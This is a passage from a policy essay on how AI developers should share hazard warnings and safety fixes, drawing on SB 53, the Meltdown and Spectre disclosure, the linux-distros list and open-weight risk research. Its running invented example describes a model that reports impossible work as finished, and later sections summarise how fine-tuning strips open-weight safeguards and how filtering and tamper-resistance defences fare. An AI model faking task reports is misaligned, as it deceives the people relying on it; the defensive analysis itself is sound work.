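Evidence from other technologies helps only a little in estimating *k*. The familiar example of risk compensation is a driver who goes faster because of a seat belt, but even a precise estimate of that effect would be a poor guide, because most drivers are not racing anyone and do not force others to speed up. Weapons are a closer comparison. Stafford and colleagues observe that major militaries have held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake, and that partial safety advances could persuade governments to deploy them. This suggests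 that fear of accidents can restrain states, but it doesn't show how much faster they would move without it.

Experiments could supply some of the missing evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. If laboratories behave similarly, *k* may be larger for those that are behind. But players in a simplified game do not face regulators, customers or the possibility of a real catastrophe.

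A developer that can't measure *k* can still ask how large it would have to be for sharing to backfire, and whether the recipient could speed up that much. The hospital startup in the invented example is not racing to the frontier, so even a modest fix would probably make its models safer overall. The developer should look for signs that fear of this fault is holding the Chinese laboratory back, such as a postponed release or a limit on how long its agents may work unsupervised. Without such signs, risk compensation is a weak reason to withhold the fix. If the developer does find them, a small improvement could do more harm than good, and the developer might wait for a larger one.

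The developer could also make continued sharing depend on restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a technology leader that shares some discoveries with a state that is behind, in return for that state's agreement not to pursue a dangerous technology. The leader has reason to keep sharing because the other state could rejoin the race, and such bargains can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the rewards for winning are high, they work only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. The model does not include investment in safety, but a similar bargain could limit *k* directly. For instance, the developer could give the Chinese laboratory each improved version of the fix as long as the laboratory kept to an agreed minimum period of testing before release.

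## How small can a developer be and still be owed a warning?

A developer that finds a hazard could easily overlook a company like the hospital startup in the invented example. The developer could write to its five largest rivals in an afternoon, but many small companies also train or adapt models, and it would need some way to choose which of them to warn.

### What makes a company a proper recipient

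Three criteria bear on the choice:

- **Exposure:** the company's systems carry the hazard, or soon will.
- **Ability to act:** the company can do something that protects people, even if it can't repair the fault.
- **Confidentiality:** the company can keep the warning secret for as long as secrecy protects anyone.

A developer's size is a poor guide to whether it has the fault, how much harm the fault could do, whether the developer can act on a warning, and whether it can keep the warning secret. A startup that uses the same training step as its larger competitors can have the same fault, while a giant company that trains its models differently may not. Large companies usually have more users, but a small one may work where mistakes kill people. A startup might struggle to write a new grader, but its ten employees could decide in a morning to stop giving its models long tasks. A small staff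 also has fewer chances to leak a secret than a large one.

Confidentiality matters more for some findings than for others. A jailbreak that works on many models is useful to attackers as soon as it leaks. An outsider gains much less from learning that some models invent experimental results, so the developer could warn the startup about the training fault without first checking whether the startup can keep the finding confidential.

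### Thresholds in law

Existing laws draw lines by size. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as a developer of such a model that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but only large ones must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and the European Commission can designate other models as posing it.

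The revenue threshold was partly a political compromise. Legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition to the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

Computing power is also a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it seems. DeepSeek's V3, released in 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (piece of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 competed with the leading models of its day, though this total is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

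California's legislators included a finding in the law that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

These thresholds make more sense for their intended use, deciding who has to write plans and file reports. Legislators wanted to avoid burdening small companies, but receiving a warning is hardly a burden. SB 53 also does little to pass warnings on. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which can forward them to other parts of government. Starting in 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary without names. A startup that relied on the summary might learn of a hazard a year late and without the details it needed.

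### The White House framework

On 4 August 2026, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to some models before release. Smaller laboratories complained that month that they could not see what cutoff the government had set. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the secrecy "baffling".

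In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that the public does not know the framework's thresholds or which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but the source said that officials had not clearly defined what counts as state-of-the-art or as a national security risk.

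Open-weight models appear to fall outside the government review, which can last up to 30 days. Their developers could benefit from skipping it, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model at all.

The complaint is more about rules and market position than hazard warnings. A small laboratory whose models are far from the frontier may lose little by missing the review, but it can't tell whether it qualifies, and it won't hear any warnings shared at the same meetings. The government may have good reason to keep its tests secret, since they could reveal what it knows about cyberattacks, but it could still publish the conditions for taking part.

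### Meltdown and Spectre

The software industry faced the question of whom to warn in 2017, when researchers found two flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, that affected most modern processors. To save time, these processors predict which instructions a program will need next and run them early, which leaves traces that an attacker could use to read protected memory. The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018) explains that someone renting space on a cloud server could use Meltdown to spy on another customer of the same machine.

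The researchers and chip makers agreed to an embargo, a period in which a chosen group prepares fixes before the public learns of a flaw. Google's Project Zero, the security team that made one of the discoveries, normally allows 90 days, but this embargo lasted about seven months. Fewer than ten companies took part in the original disclosure, according to a letter from members of Congress quoted in Defense Daily. Others learned about the flaws much later. The dates below come from TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process*, Edge's *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (2018), Tetlow's *Response to Meltdown and Spectre* (2018), and Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*.

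| When they learned | Who |
|---|---|
| **1 June 2017** | The chip makers Intel, AMD and ARM |
| **Mid-July** | Google's incident response team |
| **Around late October** | Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system |
| **End of November** | Red Hat, a large Linux company (officially) |
| **Late December** | FreeBSD, a free operating system |
| **Before 3 January 2018, exact dates not public** | Lenovo and Alibaba |
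| **3 January 2018, from the news** | Many small cloud providers and the US Department of Homeland Security |

Google started late by accident. The chip makers assumed that the Project Zero researcher had told the rest of the company, but nobody did so for 45 days. A large organisation can therefore have the warning without it reaching the people who need it.

The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January. Outsiders worked out that something was wrong when Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, accepted without his usual resistance changes that slowed the system down. The news broke six days early. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could soon tell their cloud customers that they were largely protected, while smaller competitors had to start from almost nothing. Bryan Cantrill, the chief technology officer of the cloud provider Joyent, said others had "a six-month head start".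 DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January.

FreeBSD's security team had received a briefing under a confidentiality agreement, but so late that its fixes were delayed too. FreeBSD's developers had relationships with many of the companies involved, and one developer, Benno Rice, did not think anyone had left the project out maliciously.

The excluded providers helped each other. Data Center Dynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* names DigitalOcean, Linode, OVH, Packet, Scaleway and Vultr as the first to coordinate. More than 25 providers eventually pooled what they knew in a shared chat channel, according to Digital Journal, and Amazon's cloud business later joined them. Even before fixes arrived, a small company that knew of the danger could do something useful. The hosting company Divio switched many of its systems to read-only mode, so its customers'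 sites stayed up while it waited.

Intel's choice of recipients also caused a political dispute, because it told Lenovo and Alibaba, both Chinese companies, before it told the US government. Jake Williams, a former employee of the US National Security Agency, called it a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew of Intel's conversations with its Chinese partners, because the authorities there monitor such communications. Alibaba called any suggestion that it had passed the information on "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo said that a confidentiality agreement covered what it had learned. Security researchers said there was no evidence of misuse. The dispute predated China's 2021 rules on reporting software flaws to the state.

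Intel said it had meant to brief the US government before 9 January but that the leak came first. The companies' replies to Congress, summarised in SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*, show that none of them had notified US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, before the news broke. US-CERT first linked to advice that only replacing the processor would fully remove the flaws, then later told people to install patches instead.

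Size explains little about who was left out. Those left out included the US government and Joyent, which belonged to Samsung, one of the world's largest electronics companies. Large customers had a good claim to early notice because fixing their systems protected many people, and this applied to Alibaba as much as to Amazon. But Joyent and DigitalOcean were exposed to the same flaws and had engineers who could have started work earlier.

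Kees Cook, a Google engineer who worked on Linux security, blamed the choice of recipients for most of the trouble and considered the embargo itself fairly successful. If the news had leaked in July, fixes would have been months away. But engineers prepared the Spectre patches in secret, and some of the patches did not fix what they were supposed to. More people might have caught the mistakes.

### Admission to the linux-distros list

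Open-source developers have a private mailing list, linux-distros, for reporting flaws to the makers of Linux distributions, which are packaged versions of Linux. Small projects can join if they meet published conditions. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* shows that in 2025 Arch Linux, Gentoo and Slackware, which rely heavily on volunteers, received the same reports as Amazon, Microsoft and Red Hat.

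There are nine membership criteria. Among other things, a distribution must:

- have users outside its own organisation;
- have at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public;
- do more than repackage another distribution, or explain why early notice would still help it;
- contribute to shared work, such as testing patches;
- have someone already on the list, or a long-standing participant in the public security forum, vouch for its representative.

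Most of the criteria concern whether early notice would help users and whether the recipient can be trusted with it, and none concerns revenue or number of staff. Members discuss applications in public. When a small distribution called Qlustar applied in 2014, the doubt raised on the oss-sec mailing list was whether membership would significantly benefit its users.

Members may use a report only to fix the flaw, and may tell only colleagues who need to know. Anyone who causes a leak must report it at once and investigate. Embargoes are supposed to last no more than 14 days. Openwall (2026) counted 139 reports from January to October 2026. The median embargo was 6.7 days, although some lasted well beyond the limit.

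AI developers could borrow most of these rules, with some changes. Retraining a model may take longer than 14 days. Requiring a year's record would exclude a new startup whose models are already used in hospitals, so it is too strict for a hazard warning. The requirement is more reasonable for a test or a safeguard method, which could do more damage if handled carelessly.

### How likely is a leak?

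Each additional recipient makes it more likely that a secret will leak. If each of *n* recipients independently has probability *p* of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Recipients | Each has a 1% chance of leaking | Each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| **30** | 26.0% | 3.0% |
| **100** | 63.4% | 9.5% |

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a warning, sending it to one hundred companies instead of ten raises the chance of a leak by 54 percentage points but warns 90 more companies. If warning each company does about equal good, the wider circle is worth it unless a leak would do more harm than leaving about 167 companies unwarned. A leaked jailbreak might do that much harm, but a leaked warning about faked experiments almost certainly would not.

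The 1% figure is only an illustration, and Meltdown and Spectre suggest that careful people leak less often than that. Eric Doerr of Microsoft said that thousands of people had worked on the flaws. If 1,000 people had each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of nobody doing so would have been about 1 in 23,000. Yet the secret lasted six months, and visible changes to Linux helped to reveal it. But most of those people may have known only part of the secret, and one successful embargo is weak evidence that others would succeed.

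Large security organisations leak too. In October 2026, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, appears to have mistakenly posted several unpatched Linux flaws to a public mailing list, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026).

Someone outside the circle may also find the flaw. In May 2026 a researcher reported a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag to the linux-distros list and planned a five-day embargo. The Record reports that the embargo lasted about four hours because an unrelated third party published an exploit. AI tools are making such coincidences common. In November the Linux kernel's maintainers expanded a rule for flaws found with AI, which several researchers often find on the same day. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that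 developers now fix these flaws in public, while code that demonstrates an attack goes privately to the maintainers. If rivals are likely to find a hazard soon anyway, keeping the circle small protects less and leaves small companies just as unprepared.

### Warning in stages

A sender could share a warning in stages, starting with the few who can develop a remedy, then telling everyone else whose systems have the hazard shortly before publication, and finally informing the public. The linux-distros rules already work this way for the Linux kernel. A reporter must tell the kernel's security team first and wait for a fix before telling the distributions.

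Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking in any month, and a remedy takes six months. If ten recipients know from the start, the chance of a leak is 45%. Telling another 90 a week before the remedy is ready raises it to 56%, whereas telling all 100 from the start would raise it to 99.8%. A leak in the final week would also do less harm, because the remedy would be nearly ready. With even a week's notice, small cloud providers in 2018 could have scheduled staff and tested patches.

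The content of a warning can also vary. Christopher Robinson of Red Hat thought anyone who could "add value" should be included early, but that not everyone needed the full details. In the invented example, the startup could learn straight away that it should avoid long unsupervised tasks, and receive the fix once other developers had tested it.

Staging is harder to justify when the danger is already hurting people and recipients can protect themselves without a fix. Hospitals that rely on the startup's reports would be at risk during every week of delay. The training fault is of little use to attackers, so the developer has no good reason to make the startup wait.

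### Does selective warning favour large firms?

Staged warnings still reach some companies before others, and the early recipients will usually be large. Jonathan Corbet, an editor at the Linux news site LWN, worried in 2018 that giving early notice to only the largest cloud providers would put everyone else at a competitive disadvantage. A customer who saw that Amazon was protected while DigitalOcean was still testing might reasonably have switched to Amazon. If this happened repeatedly, safety warnings would help concentrate the market. The smaller AI laboratories feared the same effect from the White House framework.

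Large firms can often do more with early notice, so giving everyone equal time could leave more people exposed. But that justifies a head start only for companies that are helping to build the remedy, and only until it works. After that, a large company that only needs to install the remedy has no better claim to early notice than a small one. Published criteria for early notice would let a small company see why it had to wait and challenge the decision. A rule against using early warnings in marketing would remove some of the advantage, and the linux-distros restriction on how members use reports is close to such a rule.

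Strict criteria can favour large firms, since a ten-person company may have nobody to spare for shared work or for finding a sponsor. An intermediary could reduce this burden by keeping a list of small developers, their training methods and a contact at each. It could then warn only the developers affected, and whoever reported the fault would not have to investigate each company.

No developer is too small to be owed a hazard warning. A single programmer whose model advises a hospital has as good a claim as a large company, because the US developer owes the duty to the patients. Size does affect how far the US developer must go to find the recipient. It should write directly to small companies that it knows are exposed, including its own customers, and publish a notice for the rest, because it can't find every programmer who has used the training step. A startup that puts models into hospitals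 should in turn give other developers a contact address.

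## What do open-weight developers need to be told, and when?

The hospital startup can change its own system the day it receives a warning, but an open-weight developer cannot recall a model it has already published, and some people will keep an old version because it is unsafe.

### What publication changes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this rollback with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released that August. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to withdraw those copies.

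A corrected version helps only if the companies that build on the model adopt it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote together. Fine-tuning a model, or training it further, on a fairly small set of examples may be enough to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have done this to thousands of open-weight text models. Most attackers don't need the skill to do it themselves, because one competent team can publish a model without safeguards for everyone else to use.

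A warning therefore becomes less useful as the release date approaches, and much less useful after it:

| When the warning arrives | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|
| **Before the main training run** | Remove dangerous material from the training data, or change the training method |
| **After training, before release** | Repair the model, test it with its safeguards removed, release it in stages or keep the weights private |
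| **After release** | Publish a corrected version and alert the people who host, adapt and use the old one |

A company that finds a danger in its newest closed model probably has only a few months before open-weight models catch up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap in general ability at four to eight months. Developers choose their training data well before release, so a warning that arrives halfway through this period may already be too late to affect that choice (the first row of the table).

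Open-weight developers need to know what a closed developer's model could do with its safeguards switched off. The closed developer may not realise that it has anything to report. If its model can plan a cyberattack but its filters block such requests, the company may consider the risk under control. A published model with the same ability has no such protection, which is why Tse and colleagues recommend lower danger thresholds for open weights.

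After a model's release, a public warning about a fault that harms its users helps them avoid it, but a warning about a fault that is useful to attackers shows them which model to download. An embargo on an ordinary software flaw ends when a patch is ready, and most people then install it. An attacker with an old copy of a model has no reason to replace it, so waiting for a corrected version does not make it safe to publish the details.

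### Filtering the training data

The most durable safeguard for open weights so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, after removing material related to biological weapons. They designed a filter with two stages:

1. A program searched each document for suspect terms, such as "pathogen", and passed any document with fewer than two of them.
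2. A small language model read the remaining documents and judged which ones to remove.

The main phase of training used only the filter's first stage and left out every document it flagged, about 8% of the total. Even the full filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Models trained on the filtered data did no worse on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text for 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training, which had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

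A filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so an attacker could get around the filtering by giving the model a search tool. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such a passage.

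The researchers also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They think good training material would be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power, because the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. This affects what a developer should share. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and models but withheld the documents the filter removed.

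Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction. Casper and colleagues suspect that successful filtering depends on details that developers often leave out of their reports. A developer may discover that its filter was too weak only at the end of an expensive training run, so reports of failed filters are worth sharing too.

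Newer methods are more selective. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens, because unwanted text often appears in otherwise useful documents. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), their filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more in larger models, up to the 1.8 billion parameters they tested. That paper also notes that developers of biological models already filter their data. Evo 2's training data, for instance, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes.

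The newest result, from November 2026, adds active suppression to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. They then counted how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does. The results for their largest models, with about 1 billion parameters, were:

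| Safeguard | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| **Filtering whole documents** | 0.10 million tokens |
| **Filtering, then unlearning after training** | 0.15 million tokens |
| **Filtering individual tokens** | 0.23 million tokens |
| **Filtering with suppression during training** | 2.09 million tokens |

With suppression, the attack took about 20 times as long as with filtering alone, compared with 3 times in the smallest models, and general ability changed little. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the text the model had trained on. The figures are also much lower than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because this study measured how well a model predicts medical text, whereas *Deep Ignorance* measured how well it answers specialised questions about dangerous biology. Nobody has yet shown how either method performs in an open-weight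 model near the frontier.

Filtering training data is better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text did not consistently make models harder to corrupt, and they suspect this is because a model can behave badly without precise facts. A developer worried about deception or faked results needs other methods.

### Training a model to resist tampering

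Another approach is to train a finished model so that later fine-tuning cannot easily remove its safeguards. The inventors of such methods have often reported resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps. According to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted several hundred steps.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) made the attacks easier to compare. It tested nine ways of tampering with 21 open-weight models, usually with 40 settings for each. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model that has lost much of its ability is of little use to an attacker. The study scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. In every model, at least one attack produced a score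 above 0.74.

They also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood a full-strength attack. One defence, TAR, reduced the average harmfulness score on one model from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. Two other defences cut the Llama models' knowledge scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1 without stopping the attacks.

Some defences did better against a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. After tuning, one of them lowered the score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may be useful against carelessness, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. A company that adapts a model for customer service, for example, might weaken its refusals without noticing.

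A developer that shares one of these defences should include the results of independent attacks on it. Otherwise the recipient might trust the inventors' figures and publish a model it would have kept private. The defence would then have increased the risk, as in the earlier examples of risk compensation.

### Worst-case tests before release

An open-weight developer needs to know what its model could do without safeguards, because attackers can remove them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends finding out by fine-tuning the model maliciously before anyone else can.

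Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss-120b. They imagined an attacker who had skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and material from experts, and another on 264 practice hacking challenges.

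The biology version scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. The hacking version completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

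OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that, in deciding on the release, the company asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High level, and whether publishing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI concluded from these results that an attacker could not, and that on most of the tests an existing open model scored about as well. The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because the researchers had not fine-tuned its competitors. These conclusions apply to a model from 2025, and the much stronger open-weight models of 2026 need their own tests.

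When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Thinking Machines, led by Mira Murati, has since reported one for its open-weight model Inkling. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's worst-case fine-tuning study, its own safety tests and checks by four outside organisations. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

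Testing methods are good candidates for sharing. Wallace and colleagues published the outline of their procedure but kept the altered weights and finer details private because they could have helped an attacker. The outline may not be enough for a small developer that lacks biologists and a million dollars of computing time. Such a developer probably wouldn't give an unreleased model to a competitor, but it might let a government institute or an independent tester examine it, as Thinking Machines did.

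A developer can still publish a model eventually after a worrying result. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then opened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer that receives a warning during such a staged release can still withhold the weights.

### Do open-weight developers have a weaker claim?

A closed developer might feel it owes open-weight developers less than it owes other competitors, because they have added to the danger the warning is about by choosing a form of release they cannot reverse. The closed developer pays for filters, monitoring and account checks, while its rival publishes the weights and leaves others to deal with misuse. On a common view of responsibility, those who contribute to a danger should deal with it, and they have little standing to demand help from those who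 avoided contributing to it.

Even if choosing to release its model openly weakens the European developer's own claim to be told about a fault, the hospital patients did not make that choice. Tenants whose landlord ignores fire regulations need a warning more than the tenants of a careful landlord do. Likewise, if publishing the model makes a fault more dangerous and harder to correct, the people it could hurt have a stronger claim that someone should tell the developer.

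The contribution argument has some force in deciding who should bear the burden. It is reasonable to expect an open-weight developer to pay for worst-case tests, keep a contact address for warnings, and postpone a release while it investigates a credible warning. The sender could require these commitments in exchange for a valuable safeguard method, but it should not require them for a hazard warning, because a refusal would leave users unprotected.

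How much a release adds to the danger also varies. If a new model can do little that existing open models can't, publishing it adds little danger, and its developer has done little to lose its claim. But small increases add up. If each of ten successive releases is 5% more capable than the best open model before it, the last is 63% more capable than the model that preceded the series, although each developer could truthfully say that its own release changed very little. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well as the increase, and Tse and colleagues advise developers to review the cumulative trend.

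Open-weight developers contribute to safety too. Researchers often need a model's weights to study its internal workings or to test the effects of tampering with them. O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 to compile their list of suspect terms, and Hossain and colleagues could not have run their attacks without published models. After DeepSeek released R1, independent researchers could study a model close to the frontier. Closed developers can use these findings without paying for them, so fairness gives them a reason to send warnings in return.

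Thinking Machines goes further and calls safe open-weight models "public goods", though it has a commercial interest in that view. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. Nobody has measured whether the safety research that a typical release makes possible outweighs the misuse. Even so, a closed developer whose model has the same vulnerabilities as an open-weight one has a selfish reason to tell the open-weight developer about them before the weights are released.

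### Whom to tell once the weights are public

After release, the developer is no longer the only party that can act, and often not the best placed. Several others may need to hear about a hazard:

- **Hosting platforms** such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope can put a notice on the model's page or stop distributing it. They cannot reach copies that people have already downloaded, and Casper and colleagues note that they struggle to find every altered version that breaks their rules. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) examines how mistakes by distributors, as well as by developers and governments, could contribute to an attack.
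- **Companies that adapt the model** can test their own versions and switch to a corrected one. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists fine-tuning among the intended uses of the model, so its developer should expect such companies to exist. Researchers can sometimes infer from a model's weights which earlier model it came from, which would help to find them.
- **Developers that train on the model's outputs** might inherit its faults. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data from existing open models, including the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training phase.
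- **Users** can protect themselves without changing the weights. Nvidia's page for Inkling advises those who deploy it to add human oversight, monitoring and content filters, and to test it for their own purposes.
- **Defenders outside the AI industry** need time to prepare when the danger is misuse. As The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* relays, AISI warns that the shrinking gap between open and closed models gives cyber defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

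The original developer should usually hear first, because it knows how it trained the model and may be able to correct it. But it should not be able to keep the finding from others. A company may be reluctant to tell customers that its most popular model is faulty, and if the company does nothing, the sender should contact the platforms directly. Many users can't be identified because they can download the file without registering, so only a public notice will reach them.

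### The European developer, before and after release

Suppose the US developer in the invented example had discovered the training fault a month before the European developer released its model. It could have sent the warning and a few sample tasks. The European developer would have used them to see that its model reported impossible work as finished, repeated the training step with the fix, and released the model perhaps a few weeks late. Filtering the training data can remove specialised knowledge, but it would not have removed the habit of faking results. Every organisation that later downloaded the model would have received the corrected version.

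In the example as it stands, the model is already public. Suppose 4,000 organisations run it, and 60% of them switch to a corrected version within three months. The other 1,600 still run the faulty version, either because they have not heard about the fault or because replacing a model they have adapted is too much work.

Those organisations can reduce the danger more simply by keeping tasks shorter than the length at which the faking begins, and by comparing the model's reports with a record of the commands it ran. The comparison applies the idea behind the fix as an outside check. A malicious user could switch this check off, but a hospital has good reason to leave it on, so the safeguards that do least against misuse can still work well against accidents.

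Because this fault is of little use to attackers, the US developer should write to the European one at once and publish a general notice within days. That leaves just enough time to prepare advice for users and alert the main hosting platforms. Companies that have trained the model further need the test as well as the notice, because their changes may have reduced or worsened the fault.

The order would be different if the US developer had found that a day of fine-tuning turned the published model into a capable guide to making a dangerous virus. A detailed public notice would then mainly help attackers, so the US developer should first tell the European developer, the hosting platforms and the relevant governments in private. The platforms could stop distributing the model, and health authorities could prepare. Ordinary users would find out later, but their own copies would pose little danger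 to them.

If the US developer gives the fix to a developer that publishes its weights, anyone can download the corrected model, even if the training code stays confidential. That includes the military laboratory from which the US developer withheld the fix. The laboratory would not learn the training method, but it could use the more honest model or train its own model on the corrected model's outputs. In this case the benefit to thousands of organisations probably outweighs that risk, especially as the European developer might work out a remedy itself once it knew of the fault. If a fix would make a model much more useful to an army, the US developer could send only the warning and the test.

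## What happened when hostile states shared safety technology?

During and after the Cold War, the US government had to decide whether to share permissive action links with states whose nuclear weapons might one day be fired at Americans. These locks keep a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. The United States told the Soviet Union about them in 1962 but later refused to help China build them.

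### A lock described in a speech

By 1960 the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons on allied bases in Europe, where an ally's troops might have seized or fired them. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, names this risk as the original motive for putting locks on the weapons, though he writes that a lock should also stop enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops. President Kennedy ordered suitable devices for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them (The White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). The earliest locks were simple, and some had a three-number combination and blocked a circuit or covered the control panel.

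A Soviet officer who fired without orders could also have started a war, so the United States had a selfish reason to want locks on Soviet nuclear weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American precautions, including the locks, to an arms control conference at the University of Michigan. Soviet officials could learn from the published speech that such locks existed, what they were for and roughly how they worked, without meeting American officials or signing an agreement. McNaughton withheld the circuit designs, how a lock connected to the warhead and how a thief was kept from bypassing it. The US government still keeps such details secret.

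The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks. It is hard to know how much the speech contributed, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep control away from local commanders, and their engineers could design a lock. But the disclosure did the United States very little harm, since knowing that a bomb has a lock does not help an enemy open it.

### Ding's explanation

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, asks why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some rivals and not with others, although an accident or an unauthorised launch anywhere could have hurt it. Ding used archival documents and interviews with experts to compare four cases:

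| Recipient | What was at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union, early 1960s** | The idea of a coded lock | The United States disclosed it |
| **China, 1990s** | Help with building modern locks | The United States refused |
| **Pakistan, around 2000** | Help with building modern locks | The United States withheld the locks and gave other equipment |
| **Russia, from the mid-1990s** | Methods for keeping warheads safe and secure | The two countries' laboratories worked together for years |

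Ding argues that complex technologies are harder to transfer than simple ones, even when both governments would benefit. A simple safeguard can be explained in words, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. The recipient's engineers have to visit, ask questions and watch things go wrong, and neither side will allow this unless it trusts the other not to use the visits for spying.

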